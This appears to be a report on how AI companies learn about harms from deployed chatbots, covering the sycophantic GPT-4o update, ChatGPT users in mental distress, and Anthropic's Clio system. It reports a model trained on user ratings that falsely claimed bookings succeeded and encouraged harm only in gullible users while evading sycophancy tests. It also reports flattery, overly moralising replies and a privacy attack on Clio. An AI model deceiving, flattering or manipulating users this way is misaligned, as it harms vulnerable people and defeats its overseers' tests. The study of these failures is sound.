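| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily |

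The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-ups, then counted thumbs-ups to see whether the training had made it better. A spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company also looks at whether people return, because that shows ChatGPT is useful. That is reasonable, but usage was a weak check for flattery too, since people also return to a chatbot that tells them they are brilliant.

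Only the expert testers noticed anything wrong, and accounts of what they said differ. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found this version, known internally as HH, too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never led to a formal objection, but OpenAI's account makes the warning sound vaguer than it apparently was.

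OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because some of its experts had a bad feeling about it. OpenAI released the update because the users who had tried the model responded well, and in its second account it called the decision "the wrong call".

### Five days in April

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users complained almost at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

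By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night the company tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

The rollback was also only partial. OpenAI went back to a version from late March called GG, though Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of those updates, and that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Since March, Altman and other leaders had been getting strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. In response to the public outcry, OpenAI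 removed the embarrassingly bad version but left a milder one in place for months, including for users in mental distress.

OpenAI promised to change how it launches models. Behaviour problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could now block a release even when A/B results looked good. The company would also test for sycophancy before launch, give more weight to hands-on testers' judgments, and release some updates to volunteers first. OpenAI said that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Only real use can reveal this kind of thing, but the company could have learned it without a faulty update, because the conversations were already in its logs.

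### A warning from simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, published five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated the effects of training a model on users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

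In a travel-booking setting, the booking tool failed, and simulated users gave the model poor ratings when it admitted this. Within a few rounds, the model was claiming that the booking had gone through. In a therapy-like setting, users wanted support for harmful habits such as drug use, and the model learned to give it.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users gullible and hinted at this in their background descriptions. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave the rest proper advice. Standard tests for sycophancy showed no difference between this model and the original, so a company that looked only at average scores would have seen nothing wrong.

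The obvious fixes worked badly. Making safety examples up to 75% of the training data improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful advice in the therapy setting. When the researchers used a second model to filter out problematic conversations before training, the booking model stopped making false statements but began discouraging users from taking the trip.

These experiments used artificial users and fairly small models, and Williams and colleagues called some of the set-ups unrealistic. They showed what this kind of training can produce, but not how often real ratings produce it. Nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that GPT-4o singled out vulnerable people. But the work did establish, without involving any customers, that training on user ratings is dangerous.

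It also identified a difference between customers and the paid raters OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will score its reply, so it can only learn to please raters in general. A customer's conversation, however, contains many clues about what will please that particular person. This makes customers' ratings easier to game, and they are also free, unlike those of paid raters.

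### How much flattery people want

Before studying real people, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared the replies of 11 models with human replies to 11,587 questions and statements about personal matters. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had been judged by the forum's community to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

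Three experiments with 2,405 participants followed. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a past conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model either to take the user's side or to disapprove. On a seven-point scale, people who got the supportive version rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which participants imagined themselves in a written dilemma and read a single reply.

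People preferred the replies that had this effect on them. Across the experiments, they rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, and in the live chats they were 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions. Many described the sycophantic model as objective or fair.

The comparison had no neutral condition, though, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. According to a preprint of the same paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". So the experiments show that people prefer support to condemnation, but not that they prefer flattery to a balanced answer.

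Two studies from 2026 help fill that gap, because both compared added flattery with a chatbot's ordinary behaviour. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave about 400 people one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini to discuss policy questions or get feedback on their emails. One version put accuracy first, the ordinary version had no special instructions, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. In a separate test where a simulated user pushed back on answers, the accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the most sycophantic version 9%. Participants still found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions higher than the ordinary one.

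*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with about 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants found the more flattering chatbot a little less useful and enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that last difference was only marginally significant.

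The same experiment found less harm than most people would expect. The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported what the participant was already inclined to do. Yet talking to it moved people with opposite inclinations closer together, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, probably because they learned something useful from it. Of 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite. The benefit almost disappeared with the more flattering chatbot. The result counts against the idea that any flattery at all makes advice harmful. It does not refute the findings about personal conflicts, because choosing how to split three dollars is very different from deciding whether to apologise to a sister.

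These results suggest that users have a preferred level of flattery and that ordinary chatbots are already near it. If so, companies would have little commercial reason to add more flattery and some reason not to reduce it. That would explain the public backlash against HH. It fits less well with HH's success in the A/B test, but HH had other improvements that users may have liked, and users may enjoy slightly too much praise in one conversation but find it grating by the twentieth.

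Slow effects are especially hard to detect from ratings. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that the effect in its title develops over time, so a thumbs-up after one reply cannot capture it. Complaints may not reveal it either. Users noticed the April version's sycophancy because it was so blatant, but people are unlikely to notice sycophancy while it is happening, according to research reviewed in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026).

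### Sycophancy in newer models

OpenAI's later models were less sycophantic. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists a sycophancy score of 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 for the main version of GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Its companion page, *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, lists a fall of 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. All these figures are second-hand, but the percentages come from A/B tests, the kind of trial HH had passed. Such tests could therefore measure sycophancy once someone decided to look for it.

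Anthropic also found Claude Sonnet 5 markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. Possibly as a side effect, Sonnet 5 was slightly more prone to what Anthropic calls "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging or moralising. Companies can overcorrect for sycophancy, and customers are much quicker to complain when a model scolds them than when it flatters them.

Flattery has changed little across the industry. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including models current in September 2026 such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's inclination than against it, and the researchers found no significant trend since 2024. Their measure covers only the first reply to questions about decisions, so it could miss improvements elsewhere. Still, the lack of a visible decline is disappointing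 after a famous failure and a year and a half of new tests.

The commercial pressure also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and that a memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Whether OpenAI needed the public to find out

Supporters of learning from release can point to the speed of the response. The update had passed four kinds of check, but the public found the fault in a weekend, and OpenAI changed its launch process within the week. On this reading, the system worked, and the harm was limited to a few days of excessive flattery.

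But the fault was already known, and it was common. A researcher had described the danger of sycophantic models in 2021, Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it. Finding it did not take millions of conversations. If one reply in ten was noticeably sycophantic, which is an invented but modest figure for a model this bad, a tester who read 30 replies had about a 96% chance of seeing at least one. OpenAI's testers did see it, but the company had no rule that let their judgment outweigh the numbers.

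Releasing the update mainly sped up work on sycophancy tests that was already under way inside OpenAI, because the company was embarrassed. This was a real benefit, and commercial pressure helped in this case because the loudest customers hated the product. But it is a damaging way to set priorities, and it only works for faults that customers recognise and resent.

### Feedback as evidence and feedback as a target

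A thumbs-down is evidence if someone reads the conversation, works out what went wrong and decides what to change. That person can take into account that the user was angry or wrong. The rating becomes a target when training automatically pushes the model to get fewer thumbs-downs. Nobody then judges each rating, so the model also learns the quirks in how people rate.

Training a model on a rating also makes that rating weaker evidence of quality. Once a model has been trained to earn thumbs-ups, a rise in thumbs-ups may mean that its replies are better, or only that it has learned how to get them. The warnings that proved right in April were the testers' unease and the public complaints, and both came from people whose opinions had not been part of the reward.

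Anthropic's study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance is a clearer example of learning about safety from a model's use. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the company says it ran an automatic classifier over conversations and found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The classifier measured the model's behavior rather than the user's satisfaction, and its results showed which topics to examine next.

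The boundary is somewhat blurred, because a company can also optimise by choosing among versions of a model. OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of the update, narrowed them to a handful, and ran an A/B test to see which one users preferred. The test did not change any model. But if five candidates are equally good and differ only in how much they flatter, and users enjoy flattery, choosing the one users prefer will select the most flattering.

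The new sycophancy tests will also gradually become less informative if OpenAI trains its models to pass them or keeps choosing whichever candidate scores best. Similarly, safety training improved the simulated therapist's scores without making it safe. A company that wants to go on learning from its users therefore has to keep some of what they tell it out of the training data.

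## ChatGPT users in mental distress

Some people talk to ChatGPT while they are suicidal, delusional or so attached to it that they neglect other people. They are too small a share of its users to noticeably change the average ratings that OpenAI relied on in the GPT-4o case, but ChatGPT has so many users that they are still a very large number of people. OpenAI learned about them partly from its own logs and partly from bereaved families.

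### OpenAI's estimates of October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the share of users who show signs of distress in a given week. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*), so these shares can be converted into numbers of people.

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
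|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, counting implicit signs of suicidal thoughts |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can show several signs, so adding the rows would count some people more than once. The figures are also weekly, so the total over a year is much higher if different people are in crisis in different weeks.

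To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like in a conversation, asked outside clinicians to review its definitions, and used a detection system to look for the signs in users' conversations. The main difficulty is again false alarms. OpenAI called the estimates an initial analysis that might change significantly.

A hypothetical example shows how far the published figure of 0.07% could be from the true share. Suppose the detector catches 80% of users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else. If the true share is 0.05%, the detector will flag 0.04% of users correctly and 0.03% wrongly, for a total of 0.07%. If it instead raises no false alarms but misses half the real cases, the true share is 0.14%. The published figure is therefore consistent with either 400,000 or 1.1 million users showing these signs.

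Many of the people in these counts would have been in distress anyway, so the counts don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. If 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, a round figure close to the world average, then about 1,500 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide each week even if ChatGPT had no effect. If ChatGPT raised that number by 5%, about 75 more people would die each week, but nobody could detect the increase, or a 5% decrease, from individual cases. Researchers could distinguish an increase, a decrease and no effect only by comparing similar people with and without ChatGPT, or with different versions of it.

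OpenAI also didn't publish how often ChatGPT replied badly to these people in ordinary use. If it failed 2% of the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning, that would be 24,000 people a week, but the 2% is a guess. Without the real figure, outsiders cannot calculate the harm to be weighed under premise 5.

### What OpenAI knew in early 2025

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had started studying emotional use of ChatGPT together a year earlier. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) combined an analysis of real traffic with a randomised trial.

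For the traffic analysis, the researchers built 25 automatic classifiers for signs such as loneliness, dependence or the chatbot's use of pet names, and ran them on more than three million conversations without anyone reading the text. They also surveyed about 4,000 users and followed roughly 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months. Even among these heavy users, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. In the top tenth, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

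This analysis could not show whether ChatGPT made anyone lonelier, because lonely people may use it more. For the trial, the researchers recruited 2,539 people and assigned each to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three conversation types (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice). They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed the study.

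*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the results in detail. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people, after adjustment for their starting levels. For the same amount of use, people using the voice versions did somewhat better than those using text, but that advantage shrank or disappeared with heavy use.

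The link between time spent with the chatbot and worse results was modest. Time spent had a correlation of −0.217 with the change in participants' social contact, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic but not the amount of time, so they could not establish that longer use caused the worse results. The study had no group without a chatbot and did not specifically recruit vulnerable people. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28, so the effect of several hours a day remains unknown.

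Most usefully, Phang and colleagues warned that effects on a small group of heavy users may not be noticeable in averages or samples from the whole platform. OpenAI had this warning from its own researchers shortly before it released the flattering GPT-4o update.

### From the first warnings to the model update

An early public warning involved another company, Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. In October 2024 a mother sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A month later, Williams and colleagues published their warning about training models on user ratings.

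Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. By November he was telling it about his suicidal thoughts, and he died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents found the conversations on his phone.

Adam's parents allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. By their count, the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week in April. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reported that the parents also argue OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, because it already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

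If those figures are right, premise 2 failed after detection had succeeded, because the company learns nothing from a flag that no one acts on. OpenAI would struggle to review every case. If one reviewer could assess 250 people a week, the company would need 4,800 reviewers to look at everyone with signs of suicidal planning. But an account whose flags multiply over four months, many of them with high confidence, should stand out from most of the others, and software can sort accounts that way with little computing power.

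Users were also sending OpenAI other messages besides the strange emails Altman had been receiving since March 2025. According to Tech Observer, Paul Hebert, who sued in May 2026 over psychological harm, alleges that OpenAI did not respond to four notifications about suicide in 2025. In early August 2025, the New York Times described how conversations with a chatbot could draw people into delusions.

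OpenAI launched GPT-5 the same month. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company acknowledged at launch that it was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress. The Raines sued OpenAI on 26 August. That day, the company published a post about helping people in crisis and announced that GPT-5 would offer crisis resources more readily and that parents would be able to monitor their children's use. It updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October and published its estimates on 27 October.

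OpenAI knew from its own data that emotional use was concentrated among a few people, and apparently that one boy was in growing danger. It could not learn from its logs what happened to him, because a conversation looks much the same whether the user has died or just stopped for the night. Families and reporters supplied the outcomes, and the lawsuit made them hard to ignore.

It is harder to say who prompted the repair. OpenAI had been studying emotional dependence since late 2024 and was working on its benchmarks before the Raines sued, so the lawsuit did not start that work. But the big update came less than six weeks after the suit, and the families and the press probably made OpenAI treat a research subject as an urgent product problem.

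### How much the update helped

More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with the update by writing ideal replies, rating the models' answers and advising on the approach. The company reported three kinds of measurement.

| Kind of conversation | Fall in poor replies in real traffic | Fall in poor replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Automatic test score, earlier GPT-5 to updated GPT-5 |
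|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The automatic scores look the most impressive but deserve the least weight, because OpenAI built the new tests for emotional reliance and mental health around cases that its existing models were handling badly. Some of those failures were due to chance, so a new model would probably do better on the same cases even if it were no better overall. Choosing these cases also made the earlier GPT-5 look worse than it was in ordinary use.

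The clinicians' comparison is more cautious and probably more reliable, although they used an older model as the baseline and agreed with one another on only 71 to 77% of replies. The figures from real traffic are closest to what matters, but they depend on OpenAI's own definitions of a poor reply. All three measures show an improvement, so the update very likely made ChatGPT's replies better, but none of them measures whether fewer people came to harm.

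OpenAI also revised the Model Spec, its published guide to how its models should behave, to say more explicitly that a model should respect users' relationships with other people and avoid affirming delusions. It routed some sensitive conversations to safer models, gave access to more crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. It expanded its standard safety tests for future models to cover emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide. These changes fit premise 3, but they came nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch and about a year after OpenAI had begun collecting data on emotional dependence.

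Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, six months after the update. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported on 1 December 2026 that his father is among those suing OpenAI. The family alleges that when Mathias asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself, it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One case cannot disprove a 65% improvement, since cutting a large number of failures by 65% still leaves many.

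### The lawsuits by December 2026

In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), the Raines brought seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. Their lawyers said they would prove that OpenAI had rushed its chatbot to market for money (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*).

OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said that Adam had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had found information about suicide elsewhere, and that ChatGPT had pointed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The last claim does not contradict the parents' account, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still give harmful replies in between. Counting referrals is therefore a poor way to measure a chatbot's safety.

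OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. That would make his death a case of misuse. The families blame the product's design, including its flattery, its memory for intimate details and its human-like displays of empathy, which is closer to alleging misalignment. How a company classifies such cases affects what it learns from them, because it will look for better ways to block users if it sees misuse and for faults in its model if it sees misalignment. In October 2025 OpenAI had largely taken the second approach, by retraining the model to reply differently.

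Safety lessons emerge slowly from litigation. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined 12 cases into one proceeding and paused them until a judge could take them over. OpenAI supported joining the cases, and the Raines opposed it. Lawyers for other families expect the evidence to include terabytes of electronic records, which could eventually give outsiders a better view of what OpenAI knew. By August the defendants included Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), and by December the proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits.

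A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for harm caused by a defect even if it was careful, but *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have usually treated software as a service. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service. If the courts agree, the families can still argue negligence, but they would have to show that OpenAI was careless.

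*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that states have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more on 14 October. The eight mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful, with particular attention to children. They also cite the models' sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to keep people hooked. Their suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one accusation made in eight courts than to eight independent investigations.

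### The comparison with medicines

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi objected to iterative deployment in *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, published in The Hill in 2023. He wrote that nobody would accept a drug company selling a medicine with known safety problems and promising to deal with them through gradual release. A drug company first has to test its product on informed volunteers and show that it is safe and effective. After the drug goes on sale, further trials look for long-term effects in a larger population. Mizrahi wanted AI companies to carry the same burden of proof.

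Defenders of early release can reply that some harms appear only in ordinary use, which is also why medical trials continue after approval. By the rule of three, a trial of 3,000 people with no cases of some harm can only rule out a rate above about 1 in 1,000, and signs of psychosis or mania are rarer than that among ChatGPT's weekly users. Phang and colleagues also argued that people mostly choose to have emotional conversations with a chatbot, so a trial that assigns them a topic and a voice probably produces fewer such conversations.

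But this reply justifies monitoring a product after release, not skipping the trials beforehand. Medicine tests drugs before release and monitors them afterward. It also lets doctors and patients report suspected side effects to a regulator instead of relying on the manufacturer to notice them, a channel that ChatGPT lacked.

The comparison with drugs is weaker in two other ways. A drug's formula stays the same, while OpenAI replaced versions of GPT-4o within weeks, so a 28-day trial could easily end after the version it tested had been replaced. A regulator could address this by requiring trials only for major features, such as memory or a warmer personality, instead of for every update. The benefits are also harder to define. A drug treats a specific illness, but people use ChatGPT for nearly everything, and Fang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that chatbots can ease loneliness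 and may help prevent suicide. If that is right, delaying release would also harm some people, though a controlled trial is the best way to find out.

### Consent and smaller trials

In early 2025, Phang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that users should be informed about any experiment on their emotional well-being and should choose whether to join. Participants in their trial gave explicit consent, received $100 and had the protection of an ethics board. To protect users in its analysis of real traffic, OpenAI relied on keeping people from reading the conversations.

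Ordinary ChatGPT users had only accepted its terms of use, which is weak consent to an unknown risk. Mathias Habib's father said his family had never worried about ChatGPT. A medical trial would not normally enrol a 15- or 16-year-old without a parent's permission. Someone in the middle of a delusion cannot properly weigh the danger, and the parents who lost children had no say in whether to accept it.

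An A/B test of a more flattering model changes how a chatbot treats people in distress, even if, as OpenAI could fairly say, the company never set out to experiment on anyone's mental health. Suppose a million people get each version, and 0.15% of those with the old one, or 1,500, show signs of suicidal planning in a week. If the new version raised that rate by a tenth, there would be 150 more cases, a difference that would arise by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 tests. The need for consent may be a good reason not to run such a test, but it doesn't justify running the test and counting only thumbs-up ratings.

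A trial with volunteers would have to be fairly large. OpenAI's rates imply that among 981 people, only one or two would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, and there would be an even chance that nobody showed signs of psychosis or mania. Researchers would need about 16,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate of suicidal planning at the usual threshold for statistical significance. That would be expensive, but 32,000 people are only one in every 25,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users, and they would know they were in a trial.

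Finding bad replies takes far fewer people than measuring their effects. For the October update, clinicians reviewed about 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. OpenAI could have commissioned that work before it launched GPT-5, or GPT-4o in 2024, without putting any users at risk. The clinicians might have missed some of the ways conversations go wrong after weeks of intimacy, and they could not have estimated how many people were in distress. That estimate required a large number of users, though not necessarily paying ones. OpenAI had them by late 2024, when its classifiers were already detecting signs of dependence. On this evidence, premise 5 fails for much of what OpenAI learned, because cheaper and safer ways to learn it were available while people were being harmed.

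## How Anthropic searches Claude conversations for misuse and harm

Anthropic built a system called Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", to help find dangers that nobody has identified yet, which are the ones for which premise 2 matters most. Clio groups large numbers of conversations by subject and shows staff the groups, so they can notice unexpected ones. OpenAI had to choose which signs of distress its classifiers would look for, an approach that works for dangers already identified. Anthropic has since renamed Clio Anthropic Insights.

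### How Clio works

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how the system of the same name turns conversations into general patterns. Suppose a user in Leeds asks Claude for help with a letter to a landlord about damp.

1. A small, cheap Claude model reads the conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants and in which language. Its instructions are to leave out private details, so the answer might be "write a complaint to a landlord", with no name or city.
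2. Another program turns each answer into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. A standard method called k-means then groups the answers that lie close together. The landlord letter might join a few hundred others about housing disputes.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts, because a description of a tiny group could identify someone.
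4. A stronger Claude model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details. It also sorts the groups, of which there may be thousands, under broader headings.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

Staff who use Clio for research see the summaries and the counts, but not the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, computing cost is not a good reason to skip the analysis, though someone still has to decide which groups of conversations deserve attention.

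### Tests of accuracy and privacy

To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, which is the more relevant test for finding misuse, its accuracy was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such topics, which may also have made the artificial conversations worse.

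Claude models both wrote and sorted those conversations, and a model's own writing may be unusually easy for it to sort. Staff therefore also compared 200 real conversations with Clio's summaries, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Anthropic's safety tools had flagged half of the 200 conversations.

An automatic checker looked for private information in a sample of 5,000 conversations at three stages. It found some in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the group summaries. The checker was right 98% of the time on a separate test set.

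Outsiders have since tested the system. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that a team at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from results Anthropic was about to publish, but could not identify any. However, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, extracted medical details from up to 65% of the artificial patient chats they targeted in a local copy of Clio. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but considers such an attack impractical against the real system.

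### Misuse spread across many accounts

Some abuse looks harmless in any single conversation. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, so a detector that checked each one separately had nothing to flag. Clio put them in one large group. Staff then investigated the accounts, concluded that they were automated and working together to produce spam, and removed them.

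The spammers were using the free version of Claude, so finding them did not depend on charging money.

Anthropic uses a different version of Clio to investigate misuse, as it explains to customers in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* This version omits the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace its results to individual accounts. These staff may also read conversations that Anthropic's systems have flagged for breaking its rules. The promise that nobody reads the conversations therefore covers research into general patterns but not investigations of misuse.

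Anthropic also used Clio to find mistakes in its existing detectors. A Claude model scored conversations by how worrying they were, and staff compared the average score for each group of conversations with how often the detectors flagged it. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the detectors had been flagging people who wanted help with their CVs or were discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. This illustrates premises 2 and 3, because people designing a safety test in advance would be unlikely to include monster statistics.

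### From a suspicious account to a new detector

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's threat intelligence team handles individual cases of serious misuse. Leads come from automatic detectors, enforcement staff, partner organisations or public information. Investigators work out what the user was doing and, if the evidence allows, who the user is. Anthropic then bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its detectors, policies and products, and warns governments, partners or the public where relevant.

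Anthropic's latest report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came out in September and covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its output. Those responsible included suspected state-sponsored groups, spyware vendors, and operators of fake dating apps.

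One case involved a suspected Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic says that in every case it stopped the activity, strengthened its safeguards and shared intelligence where appropriate. The espionage case is evidence against the fear that companies study only what bothers their customers, since the victims had no connection to Anthropic. But Anthropic learned from attacks that harmed people who had not agreed to take part in its learning. The group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

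Anthropic has also improved its detectors by studying 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that technical skill no longer separates the most dangerous users from the rest, and that how users organise the AI's work is now a better indicator of risk. Anthropic then updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk users and extended other detectors to cover warning signs found in the study.

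Evidence for premise 4 is thinner. According to WDBO, Anthropic has put stronger limits on dangerous biological research into its latest models. In its September report, Anthropic said it had found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, whose safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may well be working, but abusers may also have had less time with these models or less access to them, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

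OpenAI publishes similar reports. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a cluster of accounts from Russia that OpenAI banned in August 2026. The accounts were promoting a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. In October, OpenAI reported on further Russian and Iranian campaigns. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, and the Iranian ones used seven fake journalists, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

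Influence campaigns are easier to follow beyond the chat than most misuse because their operators have to publish something, so OpenAI could describe some of their effects. Some of the Russian claims spread far enough to draw official denials. Outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under the Iranian operators' false names, but the operators' AI-written comments on social media seemed to attract little attention. Anthropic tries to estimate how much more harm a user did with AI than they would have done without it. This is harder because nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, so the estimate depends heavily on the investigators' judgment.

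### A harm that users rate highly

In January 2026, Sharma, McCain and colleagues used Clio in *Who's in Charge?* to study disempowerment, a harm that involves no rule-breaking and often draws no complaint. A conversation is disempowering if it leaves someone with false beliefs or with value judgments that are not really their own, or if it leads them to act against their own values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that government agents are following them, declare a user's partner "toxic", or write every message that a user sends to someone they are dating.

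A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for these harms. They took 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

| What the model found | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
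|---|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability, such as a user in acute crisis | about 0.3% | 300 |
| Severe potential for distorting beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a false belief | 0.048% | 2,100 |
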